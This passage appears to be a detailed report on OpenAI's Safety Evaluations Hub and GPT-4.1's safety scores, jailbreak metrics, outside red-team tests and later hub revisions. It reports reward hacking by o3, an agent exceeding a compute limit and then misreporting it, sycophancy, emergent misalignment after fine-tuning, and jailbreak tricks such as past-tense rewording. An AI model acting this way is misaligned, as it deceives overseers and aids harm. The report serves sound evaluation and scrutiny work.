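OpenAI reports goodness@0.1 instead, and it may also have graded the replies differently. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, it wrote that its jailbreak tests measure how often a model's output is "not unsafe", and it did not mention whether the output was useful. If the hub's scores were graded the same way, some of the failures that lowered GPT-4.1's score to 0.23 may be answers that broke policy but would have been little help to anyone.

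An example with invented numbers shows how one model can score 0.99 on plain requests and 0.23 on StrongReject. Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests and 20 jailbreak techniques. The model refuses 99 of the requests when asked plainly and answers one. The tester then tries every technique on every request. All 20 techniques fail on 23 of the requests. On each of the other 77, exactly two techniques work, though not necessarily the same two each time. Goodness@0.1 counts only the most effective tenth of the techniques for each request, which here is two.

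| Invented example: replies counted | Safe replies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 99 of 100 | 0.99 |
| All jailbreak attempts | 1,846 of 2,000 | 0.92 |
| The two most effective techniques for each request | 46 of 200 | 0.23 |

This hypothetical model resists 92% of all jailbreak attempts but still scores 0.23. A single technique chosen at random will usually fail, but someone who tries all 20 will get an answer to 77 of the 100 requests. GPT-4.1's score of 0.23 is therefore closer to a measure of its resistance to a persistent attacker than of the average user's chance of jailbreaking it.

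eWeek's summary of the hub concluded that the models were generally robust against manual attacks but susceptible to automated ones. The scores do not really support that distinction. Souly and colleagues took many of the attacks in their study from social media, earlier research and websites where people share jailbreaks, so humans devised plenty of them too. Much of the gap between 0.96 and 0.23 probably comes from the arithmetic, since one score is an average over all the prompts and the other counts only the attacks that worked best. VentureBeat took the 0.96 as a sign of more robust safety under typical use, which is reasonable as long as "typical" excludes people who keep trying.

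StrongReject scores across the hub ranged from 0.23 to 0.85, which puts GPT-4.1 at the very bottom.

### Factual errors

The hub used two sets of questions to measure hallucination, a model's tendency to state false things as fact. The larger set, SimpleQA, is public and contains 4,326 short questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. Human trainers wrote questions with a single answer that should never change, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A second trainer answered each question independently, and the team kept a question only if the two answers agreed. The team estimated that about 3% of the final questions were still flawed.

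Trainers also had to check four answers from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. SimpleQA is therefore hard by design. Its questions are short but obscure, so the hub's results do not support eWeek's reading that models struggle especially with straightforward queries. Nor does GPT-4.1's accuracy of 0.40 mean that it gets 60% of everyday factual questions wrong.

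A language model compares each answer with the reference and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The third mark matters because declining to answer does less harm than inventing an answer. In tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini each answered between 8% and 9% of the questions correctly. But GPT-4o mini was wrong on 90.5%, while o1-mini declined to answer more than a quarter and was wrong on 63.4%. For this reason the hub showed a hallucination rate as well as accuracy. OpenAI's descriptions of accuracy were not quite consistent. One defined it as the share of questions the model answers correctly, and another as accuracy "for attempted answers", which would raise the score of a model that often declines to answer.

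PersonQA works similarly, with questions about publicly available facts about people. OpenAI had not published the questions, so outsiders could not run the test. GPT-4.1 scored 0.63 for accuracy, near the top of a range from 0.17 to 0.70. Hallucination rates across the hub ran from 0.13 to 0.52 on PersonQA and from 0.41 to 0.86 on SimpleQA.

The models had no web access in either test, so the scores mainly reflect what a model learned in training and whether it declines to answer instead of guessing. OpenAI expected browsing to improve some of the results, so someone using ChatGPT with web search could see fewer errors.

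### Conflicting instructions

The model in an AI product receives instructions from several parties, and these sometimes conflict. A car dealer might set up a sales assistant, and a customer might tell it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that many attacks work because models give all these instructions equal authority. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to give some messages priority over others. The model should still speak Spanish if a customer asks, since this does not conflict with the dealer's instructions. The training made the model much harder to attack, even with jailbreaks it had not seen in training, but the model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

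By the time the hub launched, OpenAI ranked messages at three levels of priority, with system messages first, then messages from the developer who built the product, then messages from the user. In the test, the model receives two contradictory messages and passes only if it follows the one with higher priority.

Scores varied widely between models, from 0.50 to 0.85 when system and user messages conflicted and from 0.55 to 0.93 when system and developer messages conflicted. When developer and user messages conflicted, the lowest-scoring model followed the developer 15% of the time and the highest-scoring model 77%. A company that builds a product on one of the lower-scoring models can't rely on written instructions alone to control what customers get from it.

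GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 on conflicts between system and user messages. VentureBeat reported that it also did well on two tests that were more realistic, but did not give the scores. OpenAI had described both tests in its GPT-4.5 system card. In one, the model plays a mathematics tutor that must not reveal the solution, and the user tries to trick it into doing so. In the other, the model must keep a phrase or password secret.

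### Whether GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4o

The hub's scores can help test Heidecke's claim that GPT-4.1 was at parity with GPT-4o. The most direct check would compare the two models' scores on the hub. An approximate check can use GPT-4o's results from the GPT-4.5 system card, for which OpenAI tested it in February on all of the same measures except SimpleQA. The table takes GPT-4o's SimpleQA score from Wei and colleagues.

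| Test (higher is better) | GPT-4.1, hub | Range on the hub | GPT-4o, earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests, not_unsafe | 0.99 | most at 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Harder harmful requests, not_unsafe | 0.86 | – | 0.83 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 0.96 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.97 |
| StrongReject, goodness@0.1 | 0.23 | 0.23–0.85 | 0.37 |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 0.40 | 0.09–0.59 | 0.38 |
| PersonQA, accuracy | 0.63 | 0.17–0.70 | 0.28 |
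| System against user messages | 0.71 | 0.50–0.85 | 0.68 |

Five of the seven rows support Heidecke's claim, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o scoring within 0.03 of each other. In the other two, GPT-4.1 looks far better than GPT-4o on PersonQA and clearly worse on StrongReject.

OpenAI's scores for the same model change from one document to another. In January it reported that o3-mini answered 92% of the harmless requests in its standard set, but on the hub the figure was 80%. GPT-4o's score on harmless requests had already dropped from 0.90 in the o3-mini card to 0.71 in the GPT-4.5 card a month later, probably because OpenAI had changed the requests or the grading. PersonQA may have changed as well, since GPT-4.5 scored 0.78 in its own card, above the top of the hub's range. GPT-4o's apparent rise from 0.28 to 0.63 could therefore be partly due to a different version of the test or of the model.

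The same doubt applies to StrongReject, where it could help OpenAI's case. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which describes an experiment in retraining GPT-4o, reports a goodness@0.1 of only 0.22 for the original model. It also reports 0.88 for o1, almost the same as the 0.87 OpenAI had published. If the GPT-4o on the hub also scored about 0.22 or 0.23, Heidecke's claim holds on every row where GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 can be compared except PersonQA, where GPT-4.1 did better.

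If OpenAI's February figure is the right one, the StrongReject scores of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o differ by 0.14, which is too much to call parity. That would be more than four times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI described as close on jailbreaks in the GPT-4.5 card when their scores were 0.34 and 0.37. If OpenAI used all 313 requests, 0.14 is about 44 of them, which is more than chance would normally produce.

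GPT-4.1 scored at the bottom of the range partly because it answers directly, without working through a problem first. OpenAI's reasoning models, which do work through a problem first, had scored far higher on StrongReject than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which also answer directly. But VentureBeat noted that GPT-4.1 also scored below GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model that answers directly too. On the same day, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o mini in ChatGPT with GPT-4.1 mini.

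## What the hub left out about GPT-4.1 and what outside tests found

OpenAI released its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, two days after GPT-4.1, with a system card of more than thirty pages. That card and GPT-4.1's entry on the hub overlap a good deal on refusals, jailbreaks, factual errors and conflicting instructions. The hub scored StrongReject more strictly. The card gives o3 a plain not_unsafe rate of 0.97, whereas no model on the hub scored above 0.85 on goodness@0.1. Most of the rest of the card has no counterpart on the hub, which gives a good idea of what the public missed about GPT-4.1.

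| Topic | o3 and o4-mini system card | GPT-4.1's entry on the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A paragraph on types of source and filters | Nothing |
| Red teaming | Outside testers compared models using images; about 1,000 hours of testing on biological risk | A score on stored prompts from human testers |
| Outside evaluators | Results from METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs; early access for US and UK government institutes | None |
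| Biology and chemistry | Four tests | None |
| Cybersecurity | Over 100 hacking challenges and two simulated networks | None |
| AI self-improvement | Five tests, one using OpenAI's own code changes | None |
| Images and bias | Several tests of each | None |
| Safeguards | Data filters, refusal training, monitoring and blocking of dangerous answers | Nothing |
| Safety Advisory Group | Found both models below High in all three tracked categories | No decision given |
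| Weaknesses | Discussed, with examples and some possible causes | Visible only as low scores |

The public lost almost nothing from the gap on training data, because OpenAI's paragraph in the card is so general that it would fit most of its models. The outside evaluations are a bigger loss. METR had 15 days with earlier versions of the two models and caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of its task attempts. In one exercise, o3 was asked to make a piece of code run faster and tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by rewriting the functions that measured the time.

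Apollo Research gave an AI agent 100 credits of computing power and told it not to change the limit. The agent raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. Pattern Labs, a security company, found that o3 could solve 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The hub's four groups of tests could not have detected the agent's behavior or o3's hacking ability.

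OpenAI also commented on poor results in the card. o3 invented facts about people twice as often as the older o1 (0.33 against 0.16 on PersonQA). OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so more are right and more are wrong, but said it did not fully understand why. The hub included no such comment on GPT-4.1's 0.23 on StrongReject, the lowest score it listed.

The section on safeguards describes a monitor that can block answers about biological and chemical threats. OpenAI simulated the monitor on 309 unsafe conversations that testers had flagged, and it missed four. The company cautioned that the simulation did not cover attackers who change tactics after a block. OpenAI did not say in the card or on the hub whether it used the same monitor for GPT-4.1.

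OpenAI's February card for GPT-4.5, which like GPT-4.1 answers without reasoning first, also included severe-risk tests and work by outside evaluators. This weakens the objection that o3 was a flagship and GPT-4.1 was not. In the same card, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 complied with only 31% of harmless requests that combined text and images, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 accepts images too, but the hub's tests covered only text.

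### The limits OpenAI stated

OpenAI acknowledged that the hub's tests were a subset and should be read alongside the system cards. It also wrote that the results were "only intended to provide a snapshot" and did not reflect all its safety work.

OpenAI published a system card for o3 but not for GPT-4.1. It wrote that the hub's evaluations "are included in our system cards", but while the cards covered the same tests, they didn't include GPT-4.1's scores. The hub was designed to supplement other disclosures, but it contained nearly all the safety information OpenAI had published about GPT-4.1.

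OpenAI described the hub's tests as "one part" of how it decides on safety and deployment. The public could see GPT-4.1's results on those tests, but not what else OpenAI had considered in deciding to release the model, or how it had weighed a good score on plain harmful requests against a bad one on jailbreaks.

OpenAI had presented the hub as the place for continuing updates and the cards as records of a launch, but cards can be updated too. On 24 April 2026, OpenAI added a section to the o3 and o4-mini card on whether a monitor can spot misbehaviour by reading o3's reasoning. So wanting to keep figures current was not a reason to skip a card for GPT-4.1.

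### SplxAI's comparison with GPT-4o

Outsiders began testing GPT-4.1 before the hub existed. SplxAI published *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025) on 22 April, eight days after the model came out. SplxAI sells security testing for AI products, so it had a commercial interest both in finding problems and in its conclusion that companies need continuous automated testing.

The researchers wrote a system prompt (a chatbot's standing instructions) for an invented financial adviser. They put a fake administrator login and payment token in it, and used the company's own tool to add rules against different kinds of attack. They then ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, in 11 categories ranging from leaks of confidential data and phishing to swearing and recommending a competitor.

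They did this in three rounds:

- With the original prompt, designed for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 failed far more often than GPT-4o. SplxAI's summary puts the ratio at more than two to one and the body of its report at three to one.
- With light edits based on OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-4.1, the results got worse. GPT-4.1 carried out nearly 30% of requests outside the chatbot's purpose, compared with about 9% for GPT-4o.
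- With a prompt rewritten from scratch for GPT-4.1, the model rejected most of the attacks. SplxAI did not run GPT-4o on this version.

SplxAI's main finding was that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely to "go off-topic and allow intentional misuse". The examples are less alarming than that wording suggests. In them, the financial chatbot writes content or code, answers trivia questions and converts units. A bank would not want to pay for these uses, but they don't hurt anyone.

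The probable cause is a feature that OpenAI advertised. According to its prompting guide, GPT-4.1 follows instructions "more closely and more literally" than earlier models. When acting as a financial adviser, GPT-4o tends to infer that it shouldn't write code, while GPT-4.1 needs a clear rule. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, said in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* that it is very hard to spell out "everything else" a model must not do. His team needed four to five hours to write a prompt that worked, and he expected less specialised companies to just reuse their old prompts.

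SplxAI tested only one chatbot and kept its full list of scenarios private, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly. The first two rounds also favoured GPT-4o, because the researchers had built the prompt for it. The results are decent evidence that switching models without rewriting the prompt was risky, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4.1 itself was less safe.

A normal system card would probably not have revealed the problem. On OpenAI's closest standard test, in which system messages conflict with user messages, GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher than GPT-4o. Customers needed a plain warning to rewrite their prompts. OpenAI gave that advice in a later post, but SplxAI complained that OpenAI had left it out of the launch announcement.

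When CyberScoop asked OpenAI about its policy, a spokesperson pointed to version 2 of the Preparedness Framework and to a 2023 post that uses the White House wording about the "current industry frontier". OpenAI apparently took "current" to mean at the time of each release, rather than in July 2023.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

The AI researcher Owain Evans studied what happens when someone trains GPT-4.1 further on bad examples, which customers can do through OpenAI's API. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk dated 23 April, Evans (2025) described an experiment that his team had first published in February using GPT-4o. Each training example pairs a simple request for Python code with an answer containing a security flaw that the assistant does not mention, so a user might run the code without noticing.

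The team then asked the retrained model neutral questions unrelated to code, such as what it thought about humans and AIs. Most of GPT-4o's answers stayed normal, but some called for AIs to enslave humans, praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice. GPT-4.1 gave such answers substantially more often.

The controls make the finding more convincing. Models trained on secure code gave no such answers, and models trained on examples where the user asked for insecure code and explained why mostly didn't either. The effect also differs from an ordinary jailbreak, because the retrained model still refuses most harmful requests.

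Evans suggested that each training example makes the model a little more malicious in general, with nothing in the data to counteract the effect, because a well-behaved assistant would rarely hide a flaw in someone's code but a malicious one might.

The GPT-4.1 results were unpublished when Evans gave the talk, but later work supports the basic finding. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Chinese Qwen models, with 30 answers to each of eight questions. Training on insecure code lowered the alignment scores of all four, so GPT-4.1's vulnerability is not unusual.

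*Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed the insecure code with examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The resulting models looked fine in the standard test but misbehaved when the system prompt was about coding. With such prompts, GPT-4.1 misbehaved more often when the mixture contained more insecure code. A company that checked its retrained model only with ordinary questions could therefore miss the problem.

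Shapiro's *Tests Suggest OpenAI’s GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o* reported another new behaviour in the retrained GPT-4.1, which sometimes tried to trick users into revealing their passwords. The headline overstates Evans's experiment, which shows that bad training data can corrupt GPT-4.1 more easily than GPT-4o, not that the model OpenAI shipped behaves worse.

For the same reason, a system card would almost certainly not have included this finding. OpenAI's cards describe the models it releases, and the card for o3 and o4-mini doesn't test how those models behave after a customer retrains them on flawed data. The effect had also been public for less than two months when GPT-4.1 came out.

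### Anthropic's tests

The most serious findings came from Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. In June and early July 2025, the two companies ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. Both relaxed some of their models' usual safeguards, which OpenAI (2025) described as common practice for such tests.

According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, an agent built on Anthropic's own model, Claude, carried out 50 investigations of each model, each lasting about 100 conversation turns. Anthropic also used Claude-based agents to generate thousands of other simulated interactions, and built some scenarios by hand.

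GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini were "much more willing" than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users do harm, including with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. The Guardian's *ChatGPT offered bomb recipes and hacking tips during safety tests* (2025) describes a tester who asked about weak points at sporting events, supposedly for security planning. GPT-4.1 first answered in general terms, but when the tester pressed it, it went on to specific arenas, explosives and escape routes. Anthropic reported that a few retries or a flimsy excuse, such as saying it was for research, were enough to get this kind of help.

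The tests made misuse easier than it would be in practice. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan* noted that the simulated users worked under a system prompt that encouraged the model to comply. A developer using the API can write such a prompt, but an ordinary ChatGPT user can't. Anthropic stressed that safeguards outside the model might block many of these attempts. It also relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results, which could have introduced bias. The findings concern GPT-4.1's willingness to help and don't establish that its instructions would have worked.

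The refusal scores in a system card would not have revealed this willingness, because GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 on OpenAI's standard test of harmful requests. OpenAI later wrote that the test had become "relatively saturated" and was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks, a harder set built around long conversations, which are closer to the situations in which Anthropic got GPT-4.1 to cooperate.

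Red teaming would have had a better chance. For the o3 and o4-mini card, outside testers compared unlabelled answers from several models and tended to consider each reasoning model safer than GPT-4o. If OpenAI had included GPT-4.1 in such an exercise and published the result, readers would probably have learned in April that its safety was closer to GPT-4o's than to o3's, though without examples as vivid as Anthropic's.

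GPT-4.1 also did badly on sycophancy. Every model Anthropic tested was sycophantic to some extent, but Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to endorse a simulated user's delusions after initially resisting them. A system card published in April would not have covered this, since OpenAI's first public sycophancy evaluations came, by its own account, with GPT-5 in August.

Anthropic's researchers were "not acutely concerned" that any of the models would commit high-stakes sabotage or escape human control. They remained somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

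OpenAI's half of the exercise shows more clearly how GPT-4.1 fails under jailbreaks. Its version of StrongReject used 60 questions with roughly 20 variations each. The "past tense" trick, in which the user asks how people used to do something harmful instead of how to do it now, often worked on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Lightly disguised or encoded requests also worked. OpenAI checked many results by hand and found grading errors for every model, but judged that these did not change the overall findings for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

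If OpenAI had used the same 60 questions for the hub, the 0.14 gap between GPT-4.1's score and GPT-4o's February score would be only about eight questions. Chance could explain that gap more easily than it could with the full set of 313.

OpenAI said it had already reported both models' weakness to jailbreaks in system cards and on the hub. GPT-4.1 had no system card, so for that model OpenAI can only have meant the hub. Anyone who looked up the StrongReject score there in May could see that the model was easy to jailbreak, and the scores in a typical system card would have added little. But the hub did not explain this weakness. OpenAI published an explanation more than four months after the model's release.

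### The case that little was lost

Some critics of OpenAI's silence thought the model itself was harmless enough. Mowshowitz's *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* (2025) argued that it carried "very little marginal risk" given what was already available, and that safety testers were understandably busy with o3 and o4-mini.

The o3 card supports this view on severe risks, because o3 is more capable than GPT-4.1 and still stayed below High. Given 12 tries at each, o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking challenges, but it could not break through either simulated network unless OpenAI supplied part of the solution. A version of o3 also scored 71% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software faults, against 54.6% for GPT-4.1, even though this is GPT-4.1's strongest area. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post guessed from o3's price and knowledge cut-off date that it was GPT-4.1 with reasoning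 added. If so, OpenAI had in effect tested a stronger version of the same model.

Good results for o3 prove little about everyday misuse of GPT-4.1, because Anthropic's tests showed that o3 refuses requests that GPT-4.1 accepts. They are better evidence about catastrophic risks, because OpenAI also ran its biology tests and network attacks on "helpful-only" versions of o3, which it had trained to answer even unsafe requests. If a stronger model stayed below the High threshold even without refusing, GPT-4.1 very probably did too. But the margin in biology was thin. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

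So the missing severe-risk tests probably mattered little, but the missing account of GPT-4.1's behaviour mattered more. A customer who read the o3 card to learn about GPT-4.1 would have been badly misled about how well it resisted misuse. The GPT-4o card was a better guide to misuse resistance, but it described a model eleven months older and much worse at coding.

Mowshowitz worried about the effects of a faster, cheaper model, and he could only assume that OpenAI had applied its usual safeguards to GPT-4.1 and checked that they worked. He also disliked the precedent. He thought even one sentence saying that OpenAI had run its safety tests and found no added risk would have been better than nothing, but the company had not published one. Heidecke's posts and the hub's scores nearly provided that assurance, but only a month after the release.

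## How often the hub was updated

OpenAI revised the Safety Evaluations Hub at least once, and possibly several times, between its launch in May 2025 and February 2026. At launch the page had a "last updated" line but no list of changes, so a returning visitor could see that OpenAI had changed something but not what. Archived captures of the page would be the best evidence of its history. Without them, the evidence comes from news reports, OpenAI's other documents and a tutorial, which give date ranges more often than exact dates.

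### The dated evidence

- 14 May 2025: The hub opened with its four groups of tests, and GPT-4.1 was among the models.
- October 2025: In an overview of its safety work, OpenAI (2025) listed the hub as a transparency tool alongside its system cards and linked to it.
- February 2026: By this month an online tutorial, *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, described a revised page. OpenAI had added the Production Benchmarks, a harder set of test conversations, and now used a variant of SimpleQA labelled "simpleqa-verified". It also described its standard set of harmful requests as largely saturated. The tutorial covers the tests but not the models or their scores.
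- 24 May 2026: OpenAI's general safety page directed readers to a newer site, the Deployment Safety Hub, and did not mention the evaluations hub. This comes from a capture by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes to companies' policy pages.

A copy of the hub on another server still has the line "Last updated: May 14, 2025". That date applies to the copied text, and OpenAI may have changed the original later.

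The revision dates from July 2025 at the earliest, when OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks with ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web. It probably dates from 7 August or later, because the tutorial's descriptions nearly match those in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that day. The *GPT-5 System Card* called the standard set "relatively saturated" and the new one "highly multiturn". The change to SimpleQA may have come later, because OpenAI still reported results under the plain name SimpleQA in an October addendum. If so, there were at least two revisions.

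Some apparent changes to the hub probably never happened. The tutorial lists the mathematics-tutor and password tests, which are missing from the copied launch text, but VentureBeat had already mentioned GPT-4.1's results on tests of this kind in May 2025.

OpenAI may also have reworded its promise on the day of the launch. TechCrunch had reported that updates would come with "major model updates", a phrase that isn't in the hub's text. Investing.com's *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025), an AI-assisted summary from the same day, follows the hub almost sentence by sentence, but describes updates as "coinciding with major model updates" where the hub has "periodically". Both outlets may have worked from an early version of the page, with OpenAI loosening the wording within hours. But the summary could equally have taken the phrase from TechCrunch,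 and NBC Miami carried the "periodically" version that same day.

### Which releases reached the hub

OpenAI released three main generations of models between the summer of 2025 and February 2026: GPT-5 on 7 August, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 in December. It also released several versions for coding, from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex, and the two gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download.

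It is unclear which of these models, if any, were on the hub by February. GPT-5 very probably was, because OpenAI already had its Production Benchmarks scores from the system card and would have had little reason to add the benchmarks without scores for its newest models. If so, GPT-5 was added less than seven months after its release. If GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were also there, the delay was at most about three and a half months for GPT-5.1 and less than three months for GPT-5.2.

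It is also unclear how much the hub added to the cards by then. In the main part of the GPT-5 card, OpenAI used only StrongReject to test for jailbreaks. For conflicting instructions, it used only two tests, which checked whether a user could extract a secret or trick the model into saying "access granted". The hub still had tests that used jailbreaks written by human testers and direct conflicts between system, developer and user messages. If OpenAI ran these tests on GPT-5, the hub had results that weren't in the main part of the card, but otherwise those parts of the hub stopped at older models.

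OpenAI has released many models since February 2026, including GPT-5.4 Thinking in March, GPT-5.5 Instant in May and later the GPT-6 family. There is no sign that OpenAI added any of them to the hub. It may have removed the page, redirected it or left it unchanged.

The missing link on OpenAI's safety page is weak evidence that the hub had closed, because parts of that page were badly out of date. On 19 August 2026, according to ConductAtlas, the newest system card listed there was still the one for GPT-5.3-Codex, although OpenAI had just added an article published the day before to the list beside it. The front page of OpenAI's newer site, *Deployment safety*, is stronger evidence that the hub had lost its role. There, OpenAI promises to share "how deployed models perform in evaluations", which was the hub's purpose in 2025.

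OpenAI kept its promise to update the hub periodically in the literal sense, at least until February 2026, since even one revision in nine months arguably counts. TechCrunch reported a stricter version of the promise, an update with each major model, and there is too little evidence to tell whether OpenAI did this for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If the updates stopped after February, OpenAI was no longer keeping the promise in any ordinary sense by late 2026, though it was publishing test results elsewhere.

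The hub was easier to neglect than the system cards because its updates had no due date. OpenAI normally publishes a system card when a model launches, and journalists notice if it is missing, as they did with GPT-4.1.

### Saturation and the Production Benchmarks

OpenAI expected to change the hub's tests. At launch, it wrote that it regularly updated its methods because older ones become saturated, meaning they no longer show meaningful differences between models. The standard set of harmful requests was already close to saturation.

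Such a test stops being useful because it can't reliably show further improvement. In a hypothetical example, a model fails on five of 500 harmful requests, or 1%. A new model that is twice as safe should fail on two or three, but chance alone often produces a gap that small. If the first model instead fails on 150 of 500 harder requests, or 30%, a model that is twice as safe should fail on about 75, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

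In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported two small differences between GPT-5's reasoning model and o3 in how they handled personal data on the standard set, one favoring each model, and treated both as noise. It said it planned to stop publishing the set "in the near future". OpenAI also compared GPT-4o with gpt-5-main, the fast model that replaced it, on the Production Benchmarks, and four differences were statistically significant. The new model did better on requests for help with violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, and worse on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual content and judged the violations to be of low severity. On threatening hate speech, OpenAI noted that o4-mini had a similar score to the new model. O4-mini scored 0.724, which means it broke the rules in more than a quarter of these test cases.

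The Production Benchmarks contain conversations modelled on real use, in several languages. Another language model grades the answers, and the score is still called not_unsafe. According to OpenAI's November *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the company built the set around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. The conversations are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain bad answers from older models. The model under test therefore has to recover from a conversation that has gone wrong, whereas in the older sets it mostly had to refuse a plain request.

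A score of 0.72 doesn't mean that 28% of ordinary conversations end badly. Benchmark results and results from real use can even move in opposite directions. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on the Production Benchmarks but slightly better in early measurements of live conversations, although OpenAI had little statistical confidence in the live measurements.

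Building a test from existing models' failures also puts those models at a disadvantage. If OpenAI chose conversations because GPT-4o had handled them badly, GPT-4o will tend to score lower on them than an equally safe model with different failures. OpenAI doesn't specify which models' failures it used, so the size of this effect is unknown. If GPT-4o's were among them, the declines in the GPT-5 card are more convincing, because the new model did worse even though the test favoured it.

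For forbidden content, the November addendum reports only the Production Benchmarks, so OpenAI dropped the standard set from its cards within about three months of announcing the plan. It was still using the Production Benchmarks in May 2026, for GPT-5.5 Instant. The hub still included the standard and challenge sets in February 2026, alongside the benchmarks replacing them.

That arrangement was sensible for comparing old models with new ones, provided that OpenAI ran all the models on all the sets. But OpenAI may have dropped a useful check, not_overrefuse, the score for harmless requests. The launch page had both not_overrefuse and not_unsafe, while the tutorial lists only not_unsafe for forbidden content. The tutorial's author may simply have left the other score out. If OpenAI did drop it, readers could no longer tell from the hub whether a model had become safer or had merely started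 refusing more.

### Comparing scores over time

The hub can show changes over time, as OpenAI intended, only if the tests stay the same or OpenAI reruns the older models whenever a test changes. Comparing a score of 0.99 on the standard set with 0.72 on part of the Production Benchmarks does not show whether safety rose or fell.

A change to a test is easier to spot when OpenAI also renames the test than when it changes only the scoring. Changes to a model are also harder to spot when OpenAI keeps the model's name.

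| Model and test | Earlier score | Later score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, StrongReject | 0.37 (February 2025) | 0.94–0.98 (August 2025) | The metric, and perhaps the requests |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA accuracy | 0.38 (2024) | 0.44 (August 2025) | Probably the model |
| GPT-5 Instant, SimpleQA hallucination rate | 0.49 (15 August 2025 version) | 0.52 (3 October 2025 version) | The model |
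| o4-mini, SimpleQA hallucination rate | 0.75 (gpt-oss card, August 2025) | 0.75 (GPT-5 card, August 2025) | Apparently nothing |

The first row is the most misleading. The hub used goodness@0.1, which counts only the most effective jailbreaks. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into its own test requests and reported the plain share of safe answers in each of four categories. A reader who compared the two numbers would think GPT-4o had become almost immune to jailbreaks in six months. The plain metric is also nearly saturated for reasoning models, since GPT-5's reasoning models scored between 0.995 and 0.999. The hub's stricter metric would probably still have separated them, since no model on the hub had scored above 0.85 at launch.

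GPT-5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model in the autumn of 2025, and OpenAI changed it within two months of launch. OpenAI compared the August and October versions in its October addendum and gave each a date, which is good practice because the model's name alone doesn't identify the version a score belongs to. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 card that scores for models still in service come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch.

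The last row of the table is a control, because the model and the test are the same in both sources. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives o4-mini a SimpleQA accuracy of 0.234 and a hallucination rate of 0.750, and the GPT-5 card gives 0.24 and 0.75. The scores barely differ, so larger shifts elsewhere are unlikely to be just noise from rerunning the test.

Under those conditions, a comparison can show a large improvement that accuracy alone would miss. In the GPT-5 card, o4-mini answered 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and its successor on only 26%, because the newer model declined to answer about half of them.

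OpenAI has also changed what not_unsafe measures. For some mental health tests in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card of March 2026, OpenAI graded every reply in a conversation and reported the share that broke no rules. If a model breaks a rule in one of 20 replies, it scores 0.95 by this measure, but it would score zero if one bad reply failed the whole conversation.

OpenAI added entirely new tests on mental health and emotional reliance in October 2025, and on how models treat under-18s in August 2026. These tests fill gaps, and adding them was better than sticking to the May 2025 tests to keep the charts consistent. But older models have no scores on the new tests unless OpenAI goes back and runs them on those models.

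The scores in a system card are tied to a date, and readers can return to them later. The hub is a single page that OpenAI revises, so earlier scores survive only in copies unless OpenAI keeps them on the page and labels them. Showing change over time therefore required more careful records for the hub than for the cards.

This matters particularly for GPT-4.1, which had no card of its own. The GPT-5 card pairs each new model with its predecessor, and lists GPT-4.1 nano but not GPT-4.1. The card's main comparisons on StrongReject and SimpleQA also leave out GPT-4.1. Its SimpleQA accuracy of 0.40 on the hub can reasonably be compared with gpt-5-main's 0.46. The card has no comparable figure for its StrongReject score of 0.23. It also has none for GPT-4.1's 0.86 on the harder set of harmful requests, unless OpenAI ran the model on the Production Benchmarks for the hub.

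## Documents for individual models after May 2025

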